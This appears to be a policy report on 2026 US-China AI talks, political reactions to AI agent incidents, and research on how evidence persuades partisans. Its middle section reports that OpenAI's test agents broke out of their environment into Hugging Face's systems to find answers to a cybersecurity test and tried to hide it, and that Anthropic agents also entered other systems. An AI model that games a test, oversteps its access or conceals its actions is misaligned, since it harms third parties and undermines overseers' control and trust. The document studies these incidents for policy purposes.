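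The two governments split the same way over the United Nations panel. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved its 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States against. Two of the members were Chinese and two were American, so American scientists helped to write the panel's findings despite their government's opposition.

Scientists have found agreement easier when they meet without official instructions. The Beijing meeting on red lines was part of a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At another meeting in the series, in Shanghai in July 2025, participants called for limits that outsiders could verify. Participants from both countries also contributed to the Singapore Consensus of May 2025, a list of shared research priorities. These meetings show that some leading researchers on both sides interpret the evidence similarly. But the meetings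 are poor evidence of what others in either country think, because people who don't fear loss of control have little reason to attend.

### A dialogue with two names

The American and Chinese governments held one round of AI talks under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024, and agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to resume them. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), citing China's commerce ministry, reports that the first new session took place that September as part of trade negotiations. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the session.

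When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two sides announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence that would cover both risks and benefits. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House also said the two leaders had agreed on the new term. China's foreign ministry avoided both agreement and offence, saying only that it "respects the US side's wording" (quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*).

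The two names need not stop officials from discussing the same test result, but disagreement over what to share is a bigger obstacle. Bessent said in November that he expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. But Trump had told reporters after the September summit that he would "rather not integrate", because he said America was at least a year ahead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes his promise not to put on the brakes, which sums up the race argument. The two positions are compatible if officials share their testing methods but not their models. Each government would then know how the other tests its models, but would still have to trust the results it reports.

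EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements didn't specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Gong Ke told the Hong Kong forum that the two countries first needed a common definition of an AI accident and a list of incidents to report. The term *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, makes a common definition harder to reach. A chatbot that spreads a rumour about Xi might count as an AI security incident in Beijing, but an American official would see no reason for an alert.

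Minh Phương (2026), reporting from Vietnam in *Trung Quốc*, writes that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, asked for more cooperation on AI on 13 November and objected to stretching the concept of security too far. China's own concept of national security is one of the broadest in the world. On 16 November, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

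### What the November exchange produced

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In an interview the next day, Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement. He also called Chinese models "dangerous" and said American laboratories had to stay ahead of them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

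The Chinese account was vaguer and mentioned no specific limit on weapons. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Xinhua's report that Xi said the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from the American government's broadcaster VOA, adds that the agreement appeared in no written statement from the talks.

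Xi and Biden had agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. If Bessent described it correctly, the new understanding is broader but much harder to apply. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government had answered that question or said how anyone would verify compliance.

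Trump said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". He may have meant that each country should regulate its own companies, but that would make evidence that both governments accept even more necessary. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's summary promised more cooperation on AI, without a major breakthrough.

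The follow-up dialogue is harder to trace. In Taiwan, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were still settling the agenda and attendees. In early December the Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, said the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. It noted that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen. That would not rule out a meeting on the 27th.

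Neither side is known to have published a result, a shared definition of an incident or a test that both accept. Officials may have met and kept the outcome private, as is normal for such talks, and a private outcome could still help them in a crisis. But it would not help the scientists, legislators and voters in each country who have to decide whether to believe the other country's findings.

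## What the agent incidents of 2026 changed, and for whom

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. The evidence was about as strong as evidence on AI risk gets, so the responses are a useful test of how far strong evidence can persuade people. AI companies and federal officials mostly accepted it and argued about the remedy. Its effect on voters is much less clear, because Republicans and Democrats had already moved in opposite directions on AI before they heard about the break-in.

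### Why the evidence was unusually good

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, and they looked in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to help them pass (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that investigators later found that nearly 700 agents had taken part and had tried to hide what they had done.

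These agents had left the test and entered another company's real systems, which made it harder for sceptics to object, as they usually can, that the test was artificial. The developer also reported facts that embarrassed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI's admission that it had missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

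Suppose a company would publish such an admission 50% of the time if it were true and 1% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 50, so a reader who was 20% confident beforehand should end up 93% confident. A reader who thinks AI companies exaggerate their products' powers might put the second figure at 10%, and would then reach only 56%. But Hugging Face, which had no obvious reason to help OpenAI advertise, published its own account. OpenAI also worked with the security firm CrowdStrike to check what the agents had done, and commissioned a review from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research.

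Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, to look only at 7 to 13 July, and that they published 91 pages on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the behaviour behind the breach had appeared in OpenAI's research environment in May. The reviewers therefore examined the attack itself, while most of what the public knows about the two months before it comes from OpenAI. The Decoder reported that METR called for deeper investigations of the worst incidents, preferably by independent researchers. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

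Anthropic also reported that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. In a milder case, they submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that companies often disclosed such cases weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. A company deserves less credit for admitting what others have already found, and there are probably more cases than those now known.

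The breach shows that current agents can do serious things nobody authorised, but none of this is strong evidence about human extinction. The agents were pursuing a goal people had set, and Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". Readers can accept what the breach shows and still disagree about what much more capable agents would do.

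### Inside the companies

In July, OpenAI described the breach as a security incident in which the models had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". By late August, it had concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) as of security. If alignment is part of the problem, a stronger enclosure may not be enough, because the agents may look for a way out of it. The new explanation seems to reflect a change in what OpenAI believed about its systems, or at least in what it was willing to say about them.

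OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in part of its training in August, and a broader pause in late September after a further incident. Pauses give competitors time to catch up, so they are better evidence of concern than a public statement, although fear of lawsuits could also have led to them.

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to "pace the frontier". The dangers he cited included loss of control, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The essay shows more change in the policy Amodei supports than in his beliefs, since he had already called the threats grave in 2023, when he was arguing against a pause.

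Trump asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their own companies. One possible answer is regulatory capture. Another is that no company wants to slow down alone, so each may welcome a rule that also slows its competitors. Either could be true even if the danger is real.

Several current and former Anthropic employees issued warnings in the same weeks, including Jacob Coxon, whose resignation conservatives had called staged. Their warnings are weak evidence about the effect of the breach, because people who resign over a danger have usually worried about it for some time, and Coxon's best-known claim was about what his colleagues already believed.

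### In Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed his ban on superintelligence in September, after the breach. But he had criticised the AI industry long before July, so the bill is poor evidence that the breach changed his mind. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, took part in the September meeting between Trump and AI executives that led to voluntary commitments, and he spoke in favour of them. People can support voluntary commitments without holding any particular view of how dangerous AI agents are.

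Congress also had to decide whether to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies legal protection when they monitor their networks and share information about threats. In September it extended the law only until early December. Members could vote to renew it without changing their views on AI, because the threat from human hackers is reason enough. Like Idaho's vote on inspecting algorithms, renewing the law would help officials learn more about AI attacks without requiring the parties to agree on how serious those attacks are.

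### What the polls can show

To measure the effect of the breach on voters, a pollster would need to have asked the same question shortly before and shortly after 21 July and to have reported the answers by party. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) has the longest series, but it ends in June 2026. These are the shares who said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life:

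| Year | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 45% |
| 2022 | 31% | 45% |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% |
| 2024 | 46% | 55% |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| 2026 (June) | 56% | 49% |

Democrats went from 14 points less concerned than Republicans to 7 points more concerned, all before the breach. Most of the movement since 2023 came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties hardly changed. Expectations about jobs moved similarly. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% to 75%, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 68%. Someone who compared a poll from 2024 with one from the autumn of 2026 could easily attribute to the breach a gap that already existed.

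The Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys also came too early. The second round ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's disclosure. That round would make an excellent baseline if the centre, which reports answers by party, asked the same questions again.

One comparison does cover the periods before and after the breach. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The breach may have had no effect on this belief, or the steady total may hide parties moving in opposite directions, as it did on trust in government regulation. The question is also a poor measure of reactions to the breach, since someone could find the breach alarming without expecting it to affect daily life.

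Quinnipiac also found that 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous agents doing it, even though the summer's most prominent incidents involved agents acting on their own. Requiring developers to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, had 86% support and 9% opposition. If Republicans made up 30% of the sample, at least 70% of them did not oppose the requirement, even if every opponent was a Republican. Trump's attacks on AI regulation two weeks earlier had evidently not turned most of his party against safety standards.

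Other surveys suggest a larger partisan divide. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that this worry rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Part of the increase probably came before the breach, since YouGov (2025) had already found concern about human extinction rising among Americans in general.

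The widest partisan gap appeared in late September, in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is far larger than most earlier polls found on how dangerous AI is, perhaps partly because the figure counts only people who chose the word "very". Even so, the result suggests that fear of AI may be becoming more partisan than those polls indicated.

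Many voters already believed that AI posed an extreme risk. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 2% did both. About a quarter of voters had therefore accepted a far more alarming claim than anything the breach could establish, without making it a political priority. An incident like this one might change how much AI matters to such people more than what they believe about it.

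Trust in companies may have changed in both parties. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. Republicans had the largest drop of any political group, from 41% to 35%. An annual comparison can't link that decline to the events of July, but it does show that Republicans were not simply becoming more relaxed about AI.

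### Too many causes at once

OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, and the two long reports appeared on 26 August. Coxon resigned on 8 September, Amodei published his essay on the 12th, and Trump called the danger a hoax on the 14th. By then the campaign for the November elections was well under way. A survey in late September therefore measured the combined effect of these events.

Suppose the breach raised concern by 6 points in both parties, and Trump's remarks then lowered it by 6 points among Republicans only. A late September poll would show concern up 6 points among Democrats and unchanged among Republicans. Republicans would have accepted the evidence and then followed an elite cue, but an analyst might conclude that they had ignored the evidence. Only a poll taken between 21 July and 8 September could have distinguished these two explanations, and none of the polls above offers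 that comparison by party.

The same problem affects claims about elites. Amodei might have written his essay because of his own company's incidents, because employees were worried, or because models were improving quickly. Candidates who started talking about rogue agents in September had an electoral reason to do so, whatever they thought of OpenAI's report.

### What Trump called a hoax

Trump dismissed fears of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity in a series of posts on 14 September. He compared these fears to the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). He also told a technology conference in Los Angeles by phone that "the robots will not be taking over".

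His adviser David Sacks had blamed the alarm on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" linked to the election and to competition from open-source AI. These accusations gave Republicans a reason to distrust the people issuing the warnings but did not address what the agents had done at Hugging Face.

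Most of Trump's remarks were about the future. Someone can reject a forecast that AI will take over and still accept that agents broke into a company in July. But one post also called "all other things bad" about AI a hoax, which could cover almost any finding. He was more measured at the conference, where he said "we have to be careful" but that this didn't mean stopping an industry. That is much closer to a policy position than to a denial of the evidence.

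His officials reportedly disagreed about regulation. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), which retells an Atlantic article, describes Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as open to it, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the federal government to stay out of the way. The account is second-hand, and it does not show that any of them doubted the breach.

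### What the White House did

On 29 September the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to let independent auditors check whether their systems worked as intended, and to try to ensure that their tools did not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The second promise suggests that officials believed agents could do this. But the accord required little of the administration, and it also let Trump show concerned voters, five weeks before an election, that he was doing something.

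Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, saying it would keep America in the lead. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge and gave the group 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to recommend what the government should do. At its first meeting it commissioned a study of cybersecurity, biological risks, and "model control and accountability", according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). By contrast, the American testing institute's mandate doesn't mention loss of control. RedState had attacked Coxon's credibility in September, but it reported this study without ridicule. Perhaps readers who distrust a safety campaigner will listen to the same concern when it comes from Trump's intelligence chief.

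Clayton spoke of the incidents as established facts. He said that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, and that the Force was considering mandatory reporting by developers. He also used the race argument. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* quotes him as saying that the United States must stay ahead of Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China.

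On 12 November the Force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks by AI, and protect them from legal trouble if they did. Emil Michael, its vice chair, described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. Despite his earlier "death cult" comparison, he was evidently working on incidents that had already happened. The administration had still not announced any mandatory reporting rules.

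### Did identity block the evidence?

Political identity may have kept Trump and his allies from accepting what the breach showed. They treated the warnings as a Democratic plot, attacked the people who made them and predicted that nothing bad would happen. Or they may have accepted the facts but opposed slowing development because they thought the harms would outweigh the benefits.

Officials' actions are the best way to choose between these readings. After the breach, they asked companies to promise that it would not happen again, held developers responsible and worked on reporting standards. If they had refused to believe that agents could escape their tests, they would probably have ignored the breach or blamed human hackers. What they did fits the second reading much better, at least for Clayton and Michael. It is weaker evidence about Trump, who could approve a popular accord without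 reading OpenAI's report.

But officials may accept one part of the evidence and resist another. A reporting system for cyberattacks treats the breach as a familiar security problem with an unusual attacker. OpenAI's admission that alignment had also failed is harder to fit into that approach, because it implies that defending banks and power companies better would not be enough. An official could sincerely accept that 700 agents attacked Hugging Face while his political identity kept him from asking whether developers can control the next generation. One reading would then explain his response to the incident, and the other his response to its implications.

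The study of model control by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks leads, will test this. If the council concludes that developers can't reliably control their agents, Republicans who discount METR will have a hard time dismissing it, since Sacks has publicly argued that the alarm is manufactured. If the council plays down the danger, outsiders will learn less, because Sacks was already doing so before the study began.

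## Which evidence changes minds across political lines

When researchers show people evidence on a political subject, Republicans and Democrats usually change their views in the same direction, even if their party's leader disagrees. The changes are small and partly fade within days, and few of the experiments concern AI. Still, the results suggest that evidence about AI could change minds even after the parties have taken sides. Many people never see the evidence, which is a bigger obstacle, and politicians may rely more on their existing views when they are given more evidence.

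### The pessimistic argument

The case for despair has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People read evidence in the way that protects their standing with their group.
2. AI risk is becoming a matter of group identity.
3. Evidence about AI risk will therefore not move people whose group rejects it.

In September 2026, YouGov found a 24-point gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who called the risks of AI very serious, but most people in both parties still want the government to keep AI under human control.

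The first premise is true only in a mild form. In the best test of how people read figures, participants were 8 or 9 points more likely to answer correctly when the result suited their politics. People with a bias of that size can still learn from a result they dislike. The conclusion follows only if identity cancels or reverses the effect of evidence. In a reversal, which researchers call "backfire", people who see evidence against a belief end up holding it more firmly.

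### Backfire is rare

Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues that opposed groups respond to the same information in the same direction and by roughly the same amount. In one of his experiments, he and two colleagues used a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, in favour of a flat income tax. They chose at random who would read it, then asked everyone to rate a flat tax from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly favour). They ran the experiment once with 860 people recruited online and once with 518 policy professionals, such as Washington staffers, journalists and lawyers. The table shows how far the article raised support:

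| Sample | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited online | 1.13 | 0.54 |
| Policy professionals | 0.52 | 0.29 |

Average support rose in all four groups, so there was no sign of backfire, even though the article identified its author as a Republican. The evidence that the parties move by the same amount is weaker. In the online sample, support rose about twice as much among Republicans as among Democrats, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance, and the parties ended up further apart. The change among Democratic professionals was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

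Coppock estimates that an article, an advertisement or a summary of a scientific finding usually shifts opinion by about 5 percentage points. Ten days later, between a third and a half of the effect typically remains. In the online sample, the flat-tax article kept more of its effect than usual, 80% among Republicans and 58% among Democrats. Only one of his studies followed people for 30 days, and it found no further decline after day 10.

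The belief that evidence backfires comes largely from a 1979 experiment on the death penalty by Lord, Ross and Lepper, who concluded that people with opposite views could each find support in the same research. Coppock attributes such findings to weak research designs and says stronger designs reverse the conclusion. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) gave more than 10,100 people factual corrections on 52 issues. They made sure to include polarized subjects on which backfire seemed most likely, and found no backfire.

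### When a party leader disagrees

Most Americans who hear about a serious AI finding will also hear what their own political side thinks of it. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) studied this situation in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. In September 2021 they surveyed more than 5,000 Republicans who had voted for Trump and Democrats who had voted for Biden. Each person gave opinions on 5 of 24 issues, such as tariffs on Chinese imports and the death penalty. Before answering, they saw their leader's position, a message with arguments and evidence against it, both, or neither.

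*Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, an MIT IDE article by two of the researchers, gives an example. Some Trump voters read about a Senate report's finding that waterboarding rarely produced reliable intelligence. Others read about the finding and also learned that Trump had endorsed such techniques.

The leader's position changed people's opinions, often by more than the message did. But the message had about the same effect whether or not people knew that their leader disagreed with it. Suppose a message raises support for a policy by 4 points and a leader's opposition lowers it by 6. Among people who receive both, support should fall by 2 points if they treat the two as separate information, and by 6 if loyalty makes them ignore the message. Tappin and colleagues found the first pattern. Outside an experiment, an observer would see only that support had fallen, and might wrongly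 conclude that the message had no effect.

Brailey and Kelly independently reproduced these results and found that they held up under several further checks. The study still has limits that recalculation cannot remove. MIT Sloan (2023), announcing the study, notes that the leaders' positions came without the talking points that partisan media usually supply. The waterboarding message also ended with an appeal to national pride ("America is better than that"), which may have swayed some readers more than the evidence did.

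Leaders' influence also lasts after the survey ends. Tappin and Hewitt, in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, told people where Trump and Barack Obama stood on five issues. This moved people's opinions about half a point towards their own side's leader on a 7-point scale, and roughly half of that effect remained three days later. A leader who repeats his position every week may therefore have more influence than an evaluator who publishes one report.

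Repetition may have limits, however. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of Coppock's book, the political scientist Andrew Little suggests that people learn little from hearing a party's position again once they know it. They can still learn from new arguments and evidence.

### Both sides can learn and still disagree

Other participants in that discussion doubted how much Coppock's findings apply to politics outside experiments. Diana Mutz asked how consensus could ever emerge if both sides always move together. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a testing rule, and a report raises both figures by 5 points, the gap is still 20 points. But a Republican legislator may find it easier to support the rule once support among their voters has risen from 40% to 45%, so a report can help pass a law without bringing the parties closer.

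John Sides objected that experimenters make people read the information. In actual public opinion, he sees many issues on which the parties have moved apart. Little answered that this could happen even if everyone responds sensibly, because Republicans and Democrats see different information. Jamie Druckman added that a lack of backfire doesn't show that people reason without bias, since bias could weaken the effect of evidence without reversing it.

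Together, these objections narrow the pessimistic argument's conclusion. Evidence about AI risk can shift the views of people whose party rejects it, but it will seldom close the gap between the parties, and it cannot influence people who never encounter it.

### Politicians may be harder to persuade

The experiments above mostly concern voters, but a few hundred legislators and officials decide what to do about frontier models. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret figures comparing public and private service providers. The politicians were less accurate when the correct answer contradicted their existing views. The researchers expected more evidence to reduce this bias, but politicians who received more evidence relied more on their existing views.

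More figures may give readers more ways to reach the answer they prefer. If so, a system card with dozens of test scores could be less useful to a legislator than one clear result. But these politicians answered a survey without advisers to correct them, and its subject was a familiar argument between left and right in Denmark. A Danish councillor probably has a firmer opinion about private companies running public services than an American senator has about how often an AI agent breaks its rules.

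In Coppock's flat-tax experiment, the policy professionals changed their views about half as much as the people recruited online. This need not be a sign of bias, since professionals who have already read a lot about taxes should learn less from one more article.

Politicians also differ in how much research they use. Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, traced citations of scientific papers in documents from congressional committees and think tanks. Democratic-controlled committees were nearly twice as likely to cite science as Republican-controlled ones, and left-leaning think tanks were about five times as likely as right-leaning ones. The two sides rarely cited the same papers.

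Citation counts measure how often committees use a paper, not whether they believe it. A committee may cite a paper nobody has read or accept one it never mentions. Party control can also affect which subjects a committee takes up. Still, if the two parties' documents cite few of the same studies, a Republican staff member may never come across the one that Democrats consider decisive. Democrats will run the committees in the new Congress, so AI safety research may soon appear mainly in Democratic reports.

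### What tests of AI messages have found

In an experiment that the journal *Science Communication* published in 2025, researchers gave Americans a mock news article about either the benefits or the risks of AI. Each article ran to about 400 words and covered subjects such as jobs, health care, public safety and education. A control group read only a definition of AI. The survey had 3,165 respondents and took place in May 2024. These are the changes compared with the control group, on scales from 1 to 7:

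| Opinion | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on jobs, health care and other areas of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Federal regulation is important | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand AI's problems before releasing more of it | No significant change | +0.31 |

The article on risks had larger effects than the one on benefits. It also made people more inclined to think that science creates new problems instead of solving old ones. A warning about AI could therefore weaken people's confidence in the expertise they need to judge it.

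These effects may be exaggerated. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, but the control group had no article. The control group ended up with 1,330 people, and the other two with 829 and 877. If the groups started out equal, those who stayed to read an article were probably more patient than the control group, and they may have differed in other ways too. An earlier experiment used one-sentence messages, which are hard to skip, and the effects were much smaller. Support for developing AI was 58% with no message, 59% after a positive one and 55% after a negative one.

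The experiment shows that opinions about AI are easy to shift, at least briefly. It does not show that the same finding persuades both parties, because the researchers did not analyse how Democrats and Republicans responded, and the articles made general claims about AI instead of reporting a laboratory result.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closer to answering that question. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen, showing how they feel about each passage. Engagious held two rounds, in late July and mid-August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

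The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, and Engagious reports that this version had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the break-in, which supports the objection that evidence often fails to reach people.

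Focus groups can't show what caused the difference between the two rounds. Engagious also made other changes to the script, such as acknowledging that the risks sounded like science fiction and dropping the claim that AI makes people dumber. There was no control group, and participants can influence one another. The result is a good reason to run an experiment in which some people read the executives' warnings, others read about the break-in, and everything else stays the same.

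Engagious also found that participants supported six specific measures, such as incident reporting and a required off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation". As with Idaho's law on court algorithms, people could agree on a measure without agreeing on how dangerous the technology was.

### Choosing who delivers a finding

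People often believe *testimony against interest*, meaning a statement that harms whoever makes it, because the speaker has little reason to invent it.

One experiment suggests that unexpected statements are also more persuasive within a party. People listened to speeches for and against immigration by Obama and Trump, or to an actor reading the same words. The speaker's identity added to the effect of the words only when a leader gave his own party's supporters a message they did not expect.

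AI companies have given such testimony several times, for example when OpenAI admitted that it had missed warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in. But it persuades only if the audience agrees that the statement damages the company. The conservatives in the first Engagious round may have heard the executives' warnings as advertising. An admission of a specific failure, with a victim who can confirm it, is harder to dismiss as advertising than a forecast of disaster.

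Advocates can also look for a messenger from the audience's own side. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* tested this on proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. On scales from 0 to 10, Republicans trusted a source from their own party 1.03 points more than one from the other party, and Democrats 1.26 points more. Support for the technology rose much less, by about 0.4 points in each party.

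A politician's endorsement can also lower overall support when both parties hear it. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports ten experiments on Covid-19 with 85,191 respondents. In October 2020, telling people that Trump had endorsed a vaccine made strong Republicans more willing to take it but Democrats less willing, and overall willingness fell by 9 points. An endorsement by Anthony Fauci, a government scientist, raised overall willingness by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties.

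Messages with facts or official guidance were more persuasive than messages from politicians, although some of the factual and official messages had no effect. Information about a coming winter surge raised willingness to get a booster by more than 8 points, with no significant difference between the parties. However, some of the party comparisons were too imprecise to rule out a difference of 10 points.

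For AI, this suggests having Republican officials speak to Republican audiences and technical experts make national announcements. But experts can lose their neutral standing. By April 2021, after Trump had turned on Fauci, Fauci's endorsement no longer had a positive effect, although that test included only people who were still unvaccinated. METR became a political target in September 2026 and could lose its influence with Republicans in the same way.

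A messenger who disagrees with their own party might also help to break the link between party and belief. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Americans discussed a political issue with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican. Talking to a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them made people slightly less hostile to the other party relative to their own, but did not change their opinion on the issue. Most of the effects had disappeared a month later, though people still saw a wider gap between their own position and their party's. A Republican who learns that Republicans disagree about AI may feel freer to judge a test result on its merits, even if the conversation does not change their opinion.

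None of these experiments used a finding about AI risk, though the Super Intelligence Force's study of model control may serve as a natural experiment.

### Pairing a finding with an acceptable remedy

People may reject a finding because they dislike what it seems to require. Kahan and colleagues (2015) tested this idea in *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*, with 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Some first read about scientists calling for tighter limits on carbon emissions, while others read about scientists proposing research into geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate with technology. Everyone then evaluated the same evidence about climate change.

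People with different cultural values disagreed less about whether the evidence on climate change was valid if they had first read about geoengineering. Kahan's explanation is that hierarchical individualists, who admire industry and invention, could accept the evidence without accepting an attack on either. Those who read about geoengineering were also slightly more concerned about climate change than the control group, so the prospect of a technical solution had not made them complacent.

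An AI developer's critics could apply this by pairing a finding about escaping agents with proposals for better defences for American companies, or for clearer liability for damage, before mentioning a licensing agency. The administration has already proposed similar measures in response to the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody has shown that those proposals made Republicans more willing to believe the evidence. The Engagious test can't show this either, because it measured reactions to a whole script.

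This approach has two dangers. An advocate might recommend a remedy because an audience likes it, even though it would not work. For example, stronger defences for banks would not make a developer's agents obey instructions. A remedy can also become partisan. In the later study of solar geoengineering, Republicans rated their support at under 4 out of 10 and Democrats at between 5 and 6, so the kind of technology that Kahan used to reassure individualists now seems to appeal more to their political opponents.

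### Demonstrations that others can repeat

A demonstration that anyone can repeat reduces the need to trust whoever first reported it. Sceptics can rerun parts of the American government's tests of DeepSeek's downloadable models. This is much harder with the leading American models, because their developers control access and may change the models between tests.

Most voters will never run a test themselves, so they must rely on someone else's account of a demonstration. Demonstrations are most useful for legislators, who could ask a technician they trust to repeat a test in front of them. None of the persuasion experiments measured how much more people believe a result after seeing it reproduced.

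### Work that opponents do together

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design and publish a study together. Each side can reject methods that favour the other, and readers on both sides can see that someone they trust has approved the result.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, to discuss the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

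The participants then looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap. This suggests that a single result is unlikely to settle the argument about extinction. But the two sides can choose a narrower question, such as whether a particular model tries to escape its test environment, which a laboratory can check in a few weeks.

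### Fixing a test before seeing the result

Opponents can agree before a test on what result would count as evidence and what each of them will do about it. At that point neither knows which rules will favour their side, so both have a reason to make the rules fair. Anyone who later rejects the result has to explain why they now object to a method they had accepted.

Suppose a Democratic senator wants a new model delayed because she thinks it will often try to break out of its test environment. A Republican official thinks it rarely will, and that a delay would help China. They agree to have a laboratory give the model 200 ordinary tasks with no instruction to escape. Trying to reach a computer that is not on an agreed list counts as an escape attempt. Two reviewers, one chosen by each side, check the logs for attempts without knowing which company made the model, and a third settles any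 disagreement.

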